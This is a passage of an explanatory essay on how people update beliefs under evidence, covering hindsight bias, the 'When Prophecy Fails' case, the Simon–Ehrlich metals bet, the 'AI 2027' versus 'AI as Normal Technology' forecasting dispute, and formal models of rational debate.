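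In another of Fischhoff's experiments, from 1975, participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some also learned how it had supposedly ended. Even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they rated it as more likely than other participants did. A 2021 replication by Chen and colleagues found the effect again. The effect is usually modest, averaging 0.39 standard deviations across the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined. Some of it may also be reasonable, since people who have forgotten their estimate can use the outcome as a clue to what they probably thought.

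Misremembering a forecast even modestly can hide a large failure to update. In the election example, the expert's view gave the government a 20% chance of falling and the rival view gave it 60%. Suppose that afterwards the expert remembers their own figure as 40%. Bayes' rule then seems to require their confidence to fall only from 80% to 73%, instead of to 57%. Tetlock's experts also remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. If this expert also remembers the rival's 60% as 50%, applying Bayes' rule correctly to the remembered figures would lower their confidence only to 76%, the same as the average hedgehog's in the table.

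Tetlock saw something similar on a larger scale when Mikhail Gorbachev reformed the Soviet Union. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that American liberals had feared President Reagan was pushing the Soviets back towards Stalinism, while conservatives had thought the system would not change. Neither group had expected such radical reforms, yet almost everybody felt vindicated. Conservatives decided that their side had forced the Soviets to change.

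### Double standards for evidence

The classic study of how people judge evidence they don't like is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They showed 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against it, two invented studies with opposite results. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers switched which method produced which result, so neither side could consistently object to one method. Students still generally found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, and found faults in the other. The researchers called this biased assimilation.

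Judging contrary evidence more harshly is partly defensible, because a study that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely to contain a mistake than one that agrees with it. Tetlock's hedgehogs defended their double standards in this way. But someone guarding against bad evidence should respond differently to good and bad studies, and LeCompte notes that hedgehogs were less sensitive than foxes to the quality of evidence against their views. Lord and colleagues objected to students treating the result of their doubt about a surprising study as new support for what they already believed, not to the doubt itself.

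Later experiments support the double standard better than the polarization. The students in 1979 had estimated how much their own attitudes changed. Miller and colleagues (1993) instead measured attitudes before and after similar reading, and did not find the same polarization. Guess and Coppock ran three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and found that people generally moved in the direction of the evidence, even when it contradicted them. People may discount unwelcome evidence and still learn something from it, much as Tetlock's foxes did.

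The double standard also has a fairly simple remedy. In a 1984 follow-up, Lord, Lepper and Preston largely removed the bias by telling participants to ask at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite. Telling other participants to be fair and unbiased made little difference.

### When a prophecy fails

The most famous story of people refusing to update is probably wrong. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages, predicted that a great flood would strike North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group, posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the members made little effort to win converts until the flood failed to arrive, but were eager to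 win them afterward. They explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which convincing other people was supposed to ease.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to challenge almost every part of this account. The group had been recruiting for months. In April, Martin believed that aliens had told her to spread their message, and in September a magazine published the group's warning of the flood. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved.

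The researchers had also helped to produce what they described. Members treated one of them, Riecken, as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, Martin offered a first explanation. Riecken mocked it and walked out. Charles Laughead, a leading member, followed him and urged him to keep the faith, and Riecken came back and said his doubts were gone. It was only after this that Martin wrote the message that made the story famous, in which God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

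Festinger and colleagues seem to have applied a double standard of their own. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On December 18 she lectured an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half. The psychologists counted the first visit as part of a period of little recruiting and the second as vigorous recruiting.

Other researchers had already struggled to reproduce the book's findings. Hardyck and Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse did not come. Its members kept their belief but did not try to win converts. Balch and colleagues (1983) found that a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm when its prediction failed. Kelly argues that scholars overestimate how often groups survive a failed prophecy, partly because surviving groups are easier to study than ones that disappear.

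According to AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'*, Kelly says that core members stayed active in UFO circles but stopped insisting on a flood. They kept their broader belief in aliens, which many of them had held before they met Martin. They may have updated in roughly the right direction, because the missing flood was strong evidence against Martin's messages but much weaker evidence against aliens in general.

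Psychologists have also tested cognitive dissonance in laboratories, but the results there are mixed too. In a 2024 replication across 39 laboratories, Vaidis and colleagues found that people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position. The theory predicts that this effect will be stronger when people feel free to refuse to write the essay, but in this study it was not clearly stronger.

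### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged anyone who expected the world to run short of resources to bet on it. They could choose any raw material and any date more than a year away. The bet would be on the material's price, which should rise if it became scarcer. Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price was higher in September 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him.

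The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, but the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

Ehrlich did not change his mind. John Tierney reported in the New York Times Magazine that December that Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually. Ehrlich also said that metals were a minor matter next to the planet's declining ability to absorb the damage people do to it. These are Tetlock's timing and wrong-question defences. The second has some merit, since metal prices don't measure the loss of forests or species. But Ehrlich's side had picked the metals, and he had not treated the bet as a minor matter in 1980, when he expected to win it and joked about taking up Simon's offer before other greedy people did.

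The bet was also a weak test. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) found that Ehrlich would have won in about six in ten of the other ten-year periods since 1900. Metal prices rise and fall with booms and recessions, and in 1980 they were high after a decade of shortages and inflation. Simon's win is therefore weak evidence about whether resources are running out. Ehrlich would probably have won the same bet if they had made it around 2000, but that would have been weak evidence too.

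Invented probabilities can help distinguish an excuse from a fair claim that the test was weak. Suppose Ehrlich was 90% confident in his view. If a fall in prices had a 60% chance on Simon's view and 35% on Ehrlich's, losing the bet should have lowered Ehrlich's confidence only to 84%. But someone who expects easy money from a bet must think losing quite unlikely. If Ehrlich would have given a fall only a 10% chance on his own view in 1980, losing should have lowered his confidence to 60%. He could reasonably have replied that 10% was too low, because prices vary so much from decade to decade, but he would then have had to admit that he had been badly overconfident about metal prices.

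### Checking an update against the forecast

Neither side of the metals bet wrote down these probabilities, so nobody can say exactly how far Ehrlich should have moved. When people do write them down, the check is simple:

share of the required update = (confidence after − confidence before) / (confidence required by Bayes' rule − confidence before)

A result of 100% means the person moved as far as their own numbers implied they should. Zero means they did not move, and a negative result means they moved the wrong way.

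The doubter in the research-speed example should move from 10% to 36% if AI doubles the laboratory's speed. If they move only to 15%, they have made about a fifth of the required update, roughly the same share as Tetlock's average hedgehog. The believer, who starts at 90%, should fall to 83% if the speed doesn't double, so staying at 90% is also a failure to update.

The check works poorly when the required change is tiny. On the benchmark question, the believer only had to move from 90% to 90.5%, and rounding would hide a change that small. A single shortfall doesn't prove much either, because people may have learned something else new in the meantime, and that can count. For example, a laboratory might have doubled its speed by buying four times as many computers. The doubter can fairly say they didn't have this in mind, provided their original probabilities left out that possibility and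 they would accept the same explanation from a believer.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people who don't update should also give a reason that someone can test. Their own example is the dispute over whether long-range forecasting is possible. Optimists could blame the study's rushed conditions for specialists' poor forecasts of border changes, but those conditions should have handicapped non-specialists too, so they don't explain why expertise failed to help. Optimists could instead say that the science of borders is less developed than the science of nuclear weapons, and predict that specialists will do better as a field matures. Under the scoring system that Tetlock and colleagues propose, both replies count as deflecting a threat, but a reply that leads to a new test also earns credit. People score worst when they go back on what they had agreed would change their minds and offer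 no testable reason.

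## Why have accurate forecasts not settled the dispute between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"?

In April 2025, two small groups published rival accounts of where AI is heading, two weeks apart. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Kokotajlo's forecasts have a good record so far, but neither side has won the other over.

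### Where each side sees the limit

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, says the main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The project expected this loop to begin within two to ten years. It argued that slow adoption outside AI companies would not delay it, because these companies face little regulation and are quick to use their own models. It also argued that companies with superintelligence could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

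Narayanan and Kapoor think deployment limits how quickly AI affects society. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they describe four stages between a new method and its effects. Developers build a model, they turn it into products, users learn to work with the products, and then organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better AI does little to speed up the last ones. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

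The two sides agree on what would show Narayanan and Kapoor to be wrong. Their joint essay in Asterisk defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* side broadly accepts that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think developers can't produce strong AGI in a laboratory and will need slow feedback from the real world. Since this test may take ten years, people look at how well each side has forecast so far.

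### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with him. It had training runs costing over $100 million by 2023, a fight between the United States and China over chips (in 2024, two years late), models that write "notes to self" before answering, and useful AI assistants in 2026. All of this happened in some form. Early in 2025 a reader graded the predictions for the first three years:

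| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column corrects the published totals of 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33, not the stated 35. Just over half the predictions were fully correct and a fifth were wrong, with most of the mistakes in the last year. The grades are rough, since the reader spent about an hour on them and mostly went by intuition. The reader changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

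Kokotajlo's biggest miss was expecting AI propaganda and censorship to grow so much that American liberals and conservatives would be using separate internets by 2026. He now says he was probably wrong, though he is unsure how much hidden influence AI has. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did.

Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded to one of them on a podcast. This fits their view that AI's capabilities are easier to predict than its effects. Kokotajlo replies that he did not generally overestimate how fast AI would spread. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and told Collier that there were already billions. Both sides can therefore find support in his essay, and its most accurate predictions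 were about technical progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't need to deny.

### What a good record is worth

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should make people trust him on *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. *AI 2027* forecasts fewer years ahead than the 2021 essay did, but more technological changes have to happen for it to be right. The 2021 essay covered the steps from text predictors to chatbots, to models that reason in writing, to agents. *AI 2027* adds large organizations of AI agents, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion.

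Some invented numbers make his answer more exact. A reader starts with a 30% chance that Kokotajlo is unusually good at forecasting AI. An unusually good forecaster would have had a 50% chance of a record like his, and an ordinary one 10%, so the record raises the reader's 30% to 68%. The reader also gives the intelligence explosion a 40% chance if Kokotajlo is unusually good and 10% if he isn't. The record therefore raises the reader's estimate for the explosion only from 19% to 30%.

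Belief in the explosion would rise less if foreseeing chatbots and agents takes a different skill from foreseeing an intelligence explosion. If the reader lowers the 40% to 20%, the record moves that belief from 13% to 17%. Selection also matters, because many people made predictions about AI in 2021 and magazines interview the ones who turned out to be right. Some ordinary forecasters will have been lucky, so the chance that a well-known forecaster has a record like this without special skill may be more like 25% than 10%. With that change alone, belief in the explosion rises from 19% to 24%.

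### *AI 2027* at 65% of its predicted pace

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. A score of 100% means that progress kept to the scenario's schedule, and 50% means that it went half as fast. Overall, the project put the pace of its numerical predictions at about 65%, and judged most of the others to be on schedule. A simple average of the 15 numerical predictions would have been 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. Some of the results were:

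| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. That is a delay of a year or two, whereas "AI as Normal Technology" expects change to take decades. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen had not expected their scenario to keep to schedule anyway. When they published it, their median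 dates for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for the other two.

The forecast did worst on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. In spring 2026, the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and stood at only 17% of the prediction. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that this figure was easy to misread. They had come to think that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario, and by the end of the year their estimate of uplift had only reached their original starting estimate. Kokotajlo said uplift had grown about as fast as predicted, but from a lower base.

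That is a fair correction, but "AI 2027" had still overestimated how much AI would speed up research, which its argument depends on most. The scenario had AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. Lifland points out that nobody can observe this speedup directly, and the available evidence was thin. In a controlled trial by the evaluator METR, programmers took longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. That would mean a much smaller gain for research as a whole, because experiments also need scarce computing power. By November 2026 the project had sharply shortened its timelines, mainly because it estimated that AI was already accelerating one laboratory's research.

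Whatever grades the forecasts in "AI 2027" receive, they give only half of a likelihood ratio. The other half would be the probability of the same results under "AI as Normal Technology", but Narayanan and Kapoor never predicted a pace for benchmarks or computing power. They allow for rapid progress in capabilities, so even progress at 100% of the pace predicted in "AI 2027" would not have been a great problem for their view.

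Revenue should be stronger evidence, because customers pay for AI only once they have begun to use it. Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that by spring AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and they saw this as a sign that businesses were adopting AI quickly. Second Thoughts agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $60 billion a year was extraordinary for such a young technology, but said it also seemed low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores implied. One would expect such a shortfall if businesses find AI hard to put to use. To decide between these readings, someone would have needed to say beforehand how much revenue would be consistent with slow adoption.

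### Sound premises and a wrong date

A forecast with a well-supported argument can still be wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities by asking how much computation training such a system would take and when developers would have that much. Nobody knew how much it would take, so Cotra averaged five guesses, including one based on the human brain. The central date in the report, known as Bio Anchors, was in the 2050s.

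In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and worked on *AI 2027*, finds that most of the disputed premises in Cotra's report held up. AI has improved largely through more computation, and Cotra was close on both how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her big mistake was to assume that algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that get the same result from less computation, would be about 30% a year. Later data from Epoch AI suggested about 200%. The low figure came mainly from one paper on image recognition, and Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

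Differences in growth rates compound. Cotra's assumptions implied that the computation available for training, adjusted for better methods, would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while Epoch AI's figures imply a factor of 10.7. In 2020, developers still needed to increase this computation by something like a factor of a trillion. That takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. The real model is more complicated, but the effect is similar. Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which allowed for AI helping with research, had a median of 2043. When John Crox put in Epoch AI's rates, the median moved to 2030.

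A forecast can be right about most things and still depend on one number that nobody has checked well. For Cotra that number was algorithmic progress, and for *AI 2027* it is probably uplift. Correct forecasts of revenue and data centres are little evidence that either number is right. This doesn't favour the sceptics, though, because a bad estimate can be wrong in either direction, and Cotra's mistake made the predicted date too late. Alexander complains that many critics took the report's uncertainty as a reason to assume nothing dramatic would happen soon.

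### Two days without a disagreement

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop that included Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements between the two sides about the near term. To their surprise, they found none, and Carlini then brought members of both groups together to write the joint essay.

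The two sides agree on benchmark forecasts but disagree about what benchmarks show. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the ability people take them to measure. An AI that outscores every programmer on SWE-bench might still be unable to replace one, and they expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* also describes a gap between scores and usefulness, but a smaller one, and it treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Both sides expect AI to reach a perfect score on RE-Bench, but that would impress Narayanan and Kapoor much less.

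The newsletter Second Thoughts first wrote that the two views do not diverge in their predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that this would mean no earlier evidence could favour either view, and the newsletter changed the wording to "do not diverge much". Lifland expects a good deal of evidence before then, but worries that people won't adjust their views because none of it will be conclusive.

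The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. To show that it is spreading fast, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. They remark that each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence comes in. As with the chess game, the two sides disagree about a background fact, in this case which kinds of use matter.

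### Does the normal-technology view escape the evidence?

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people who found it disappointing became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The two responded that a weak model was no evidence for their view, because they had never argued that capabilities would stop improving. By the same reasoning, they wrote, "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" should not count against it.

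Narayanan and Kapoor also say that recursive self-improvement is a crux for Alexander but not for them, because a better technical design would not remove the obstacles outside the AI system. Critics can see this as a way of avoiding every test. The AI Futures Project complains that it could not get them to give a probability of transformative AI by any date. When its members ask what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it will look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

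Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", argue that detailed scenarios for distant years make sense only to people who already share the assumptions behind "AI 2027". They offer their own view as advice as well as a prediction, because the future depends partly on the choices people and institutions make. They would rather improve measurements of the present, and are turning their leaderboard for AI agents into a warning system for abilities that could transform an industry. Once AI reached those thresholds, they say, their claims about the other obstacles to such a transformation would face a much harder test.

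Part of this defence is convincing. Their rule about breakthroughs applies in both directions, and they stated it when events seemed to favour their view. Unlike Tetlock's hedgehogs, they declined to claim an easy success. They also say that strong AGI within a decade would refute them. But they describe their central claim as almost tautological and "very weak", and a claim that rules out so little gains little support from events consistent with it. Without dates or probabilities, nobody can say how surprising rapid adoption would be for them.

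Their position on recursive self-improvement is also less firm than it first appears. In a footnote to the same piece, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Whether that makes it a crux depends on how much more likely, and they give no figure. If their chance of being wrong rose from 10% to 60%, recursive self-improvement would clearly be a crux, but a rise from 10% to 15% wouldn't be enough.

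By July 2026, the exception was no longer confined to a footnote. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He said that people should take the possibility seriously, but that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception was already in the 2025 footnote, so it isn't a new excuse. The keynote brings him closer to Alexander on what would matter, though they still disagree about what would follow.

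### New science before 2029

Events in 2026 have cast doubt on at least one prediction in the joint essay. All its authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by August 2026 language models were solving important open problems in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. If mathematics counts as science, AI has made new discoveries more than two years before the date in the essay. The word "independently" is still open to dispute, since Alpöge, a professional mathematician, worked with Claude on that proof. The essay doesn't specify whether a person may choose the problem or suggest an approach, or whether a proof counts at all. Someone determined to defend the prediction could do so for a while, but it looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

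When a prediction that both sides shared fails, the failure can still favour one of them. The *AI 2027* team wrote that they agreed "only barely" with the essay's expectations for early 2029. Perhaps they gave AI a 35% chance of independent discovery by then, while Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 10%. Both sides would have said "probably not", and people searching for strong disagreements would have passed over the question. Yet if AI did make such a discovery, the likelihood ratio would be 3.5, enough to move an undecided person from 50% to 78% in favour of the faster view. These probabilities are guesses, and nobody wrote down the real ones. The workshop participants might have found more disagreements if they had compared numbers.

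The mathematical results support the AI Futures Project's view that AI can do original research, which the self-improvement loop requires. They also undercut a secondary claim by Narayanan and Kapoor, who said in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. But the main argument of their 2025 essay is that the most valuable new knowledge will often require experiments on people and organizations, such as drug trials, and that society will not let these go much faster. Mathematical proofs don't require such experiments, so the results barely affect this argument. A new medicine that AI developed and brought into use in a fraction of the usual time would be much harder to reconcile with it.

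### Can AI out-forecast people?

Narayanan and Kapoor did make one bold prediction about capabilities, which was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They argued that much of politics is unpredictable for anyone, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. In chess, by contrast, a computer gains a lot from calculating further than a person can.

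The AI Futures Project agreed that there must be some limit to forecasting ability, but saw no reason for it to be at the human level. It argued that people might have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980 and at individual superforecasters in 2010, and would have been wrong both times. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander admits that he never found a decisive refutation of the prediction and calls it "a great test case".

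The longest-running comparison comes from Metaculus, which sets a team of the best AI forecasting bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means that the people did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
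|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but by the summer only four did. The questions cover business, technology and sport as well as politics, so this is not exactly the test Narayanan and Kapoor described.

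Other results point the same way. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, had its first AI winner on September 5, 2026. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that season's cup. But luck can strongly affect the result of a single contest with about fifty questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark.

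Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that last comparison. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. Some AI systems may also be copying prediction markets. In earlier tests, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The institute acknowledges that its human baseline is ageing and planned a new round for the autumn. The objection about teams matters because Narayanan and Kapoor had mentioned teams. But the Metaculus comparison, which uses fresh forecasts and combines those of ten professionals, also comes out nearly level. It combines them by taking a median or an average, however,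 which may improve accuracy less than discussion would.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than people at forecasting. At the end of 2026 that prediction has not failed, since AI has so far only drawn level. The AI Futures Project would also expect to see parity on the way to something much better, and parity doesn't show whether people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. AI's sharp improvement between 2025 and 2026 did change some minds about AI forecasting itself. De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, and now thinks they are close.

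The next result should be more informative. If AI stays near the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the limit gains support, and if it pulls well ahead, the claim fails. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probability, but someone who confidently shares their view might say 10%. Given those figures, a person evenly split between the two views of human ability would raise their belief in Alexander's from 50% to 88% after a clear AI lead, or lower it to 25% after a plateau. Few other questions in this dispute could move people that far in both directions. Alexander expected in July 2026 that the answer would be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

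That will work only if the two sides agree on what the prediction means, but it has no deadline and no numerical threshold for "meaningfully." Alexander's rough estimates suggest that, for events that go on to happen, the best possible AI might move a market from 50% to an average of between 54% and 62%. He would find that exciting, but someone else could call a four-point change meaningless.

Letting the humans use "simple automated tools" is a bigger problem. Narayanan and Kapoor defended the prediction in September 2025 and added that advances in AI can improve the human side of the comparison too. That is true, but a human team that may consult the best AI forecaster can always copy its answer and never fall far behind, which would make the prediction almost impossible to refute. A fair test would let people use the tools that were ordinary in April 2025 but not see the competing AI's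 forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have published a reply to the 2026 results, so it isn't clear whether they would accept those terms.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that AI equalled or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But the experts Alexander consulted thought it was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Governments and companies often need answers to conditional questions, so a lead on ordinary ones might be less useful to them than it sounds.

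A decisive AI victory over human forecasters would weaken the normal-technology view's case against superintelligence much more than its economic argument. Narayanan and Kapoor base the case against superintelligence partly on the idea that people are already near the limit in many important skills. If they were wrong about forecasting, they would have less reason to trust that idea about persuasion, where they made the same prediction. Their economic argument would lose little, because it doesn't depend on people being better forecasters than machines. An investment bank could have an AI that forecasts better than any of its analysts and still take years to let it make decisions.

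## How can a debate change the position people fall back to without changing their minds?

People can leave a debate with the same opinions they brought and still respond differently to later news, because the debate has changed the position they will retreat to. Suppose a sceptic denies three claims:

- p: AI can do research mathematics.
- r: AI can replace researchers.
- s: AI will transform the economy within a decade.

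An opponent argues that research mathematics is so demanding that an AI capable of it could replace researchers in general. The sceptic agrees that the first ability would imply the second but still thinks AI will have neither, so a survey taken that evening would find no change. If AI later proves able to do research mathematics, as it had by late 2026, the sceptic can't reply that mathematics is a special case without withdrawing that concession.

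### Eight positions and one argument

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* models this formally. A position marks each disputed claim as true or false, so three claims, p, r and s, allow 2³ = 8 positions. Each position is written as three digits in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the sceptic's is 000. Each argument makes some positions untenable. "If p, then r" rules out the positions where p is true and r is false, which are 100 and 101. It doesn't rule out any position where p is false, including the sceptic's.

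When an argument rules out a debater's position, they move to the tenable position that requires the fewest changes of opinion, choosing at random if several are equally close. Once ruled out, a position never becomes tenable again. The model includes only arguments, not news. A natural way to add news is to have learning p rule out all four positions that deny p.

| What the sceptic accepted before learning p | Positions left after p | Nearest to 000 |
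|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 100: accepts p, denies r and s |
| "If p, then r" | 110, 111 | 110: accepts p and r, denies s |

Either way, the sceptic still denies s. If they had also accepted that replacing researchers would transform the economy within a decade, only 111 would be left, and the same news would reverse their opinion on all three claims. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that second argument, so they would expect the economy to change slowly even if r were true.

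If the sceptic learns p first and accepts the argument later, they move from 000 to 100 and then to 110, so they end up in the same position. But the argument is harder to accept in this order, because accepting it now means immediately giving up their denial of r, whereas before p they could have accepted it without changing any opinion. This gives them a strong incentive to find a flaw in the argument.

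The sceptic may even have supplied the argument. "AI can't replace researchers, so it can't do research mathematics" rules out the same two positions, and in the model, arguments that rule out the same positions are equivalent. The same thing happened with the belief that olympiad mathematics needs general intelligence, which supported the sceptic's case until AI won a gold medal.

### Progress that nobody's opinion reflects

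The model builds on the theory of dialectical structures, which the philosopher Gregor Betz developed and used in *Debate Dynamics* (2013) to test, through simulations, whether controversy leads people to agreement and to the truth. The theory breaks each argument into premises and a conclusion, and links two arguments when the conclusion of one supports or contradicts a premise of the other. A position is acceptable only if it is consistent with all the arguments.

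Kopecky (2025), in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, describes Betz's measure of how far a debate has progressed, called inferential density:

D = (n − log₂ σ) / n

Here n is the number of claims and σ is the number of tenable positions. D is 0 when every position is tenable and 1 when only one is left. In the example, "if p, then r" reduces σ from 8 to 6, so D rises from 0 to 0.14 although the sceptic's opinions haven't changed. Learning p then reduces σ to 2 and raises D to 0.67. Without that argument, learning p would have raised D only to 0.33.

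Stated opinions can even move apart while density rises. In Kopecky's simulations, groups polarized most when their members kept arguing from one thing they already believed to another. Both sides can use "if p, then r" in this way. A believer who accepts p uses it to support r, and a sceptic who denies r uses it to argue against p.

### What the simulated debaters want

The debaters in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each has the payoff

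u = w × v − d

where v is the number of their beliefs that are true at the end and d is the number of times they changed an opinion along the way. The weight w is the number of changes they would put up with to gain one true belief. Two debaters start from random positions and take turns at random, and the debate may end after any argument. In the basic version, no argument ever rules out the truth. Each debater follows one of sixteen rules for choosing premises and conclusions, such as arguing from what the opponent accepts, or else refuses to debate.

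If the debaters care little about truth, both refuse to debate, and on average half their beliefs are true, as they would be by chance. If they care a great deal and the debate is short, both do best by looking for contradictions in their own positions. In longer debates, one of them often does this while the other avoids the risk of being refuted. In a narrow range of cases, debaters who care more about truth end up with fewer true beliefs. If debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, refusing to debate becomes attractive again, because an argument may take them further from the truth.

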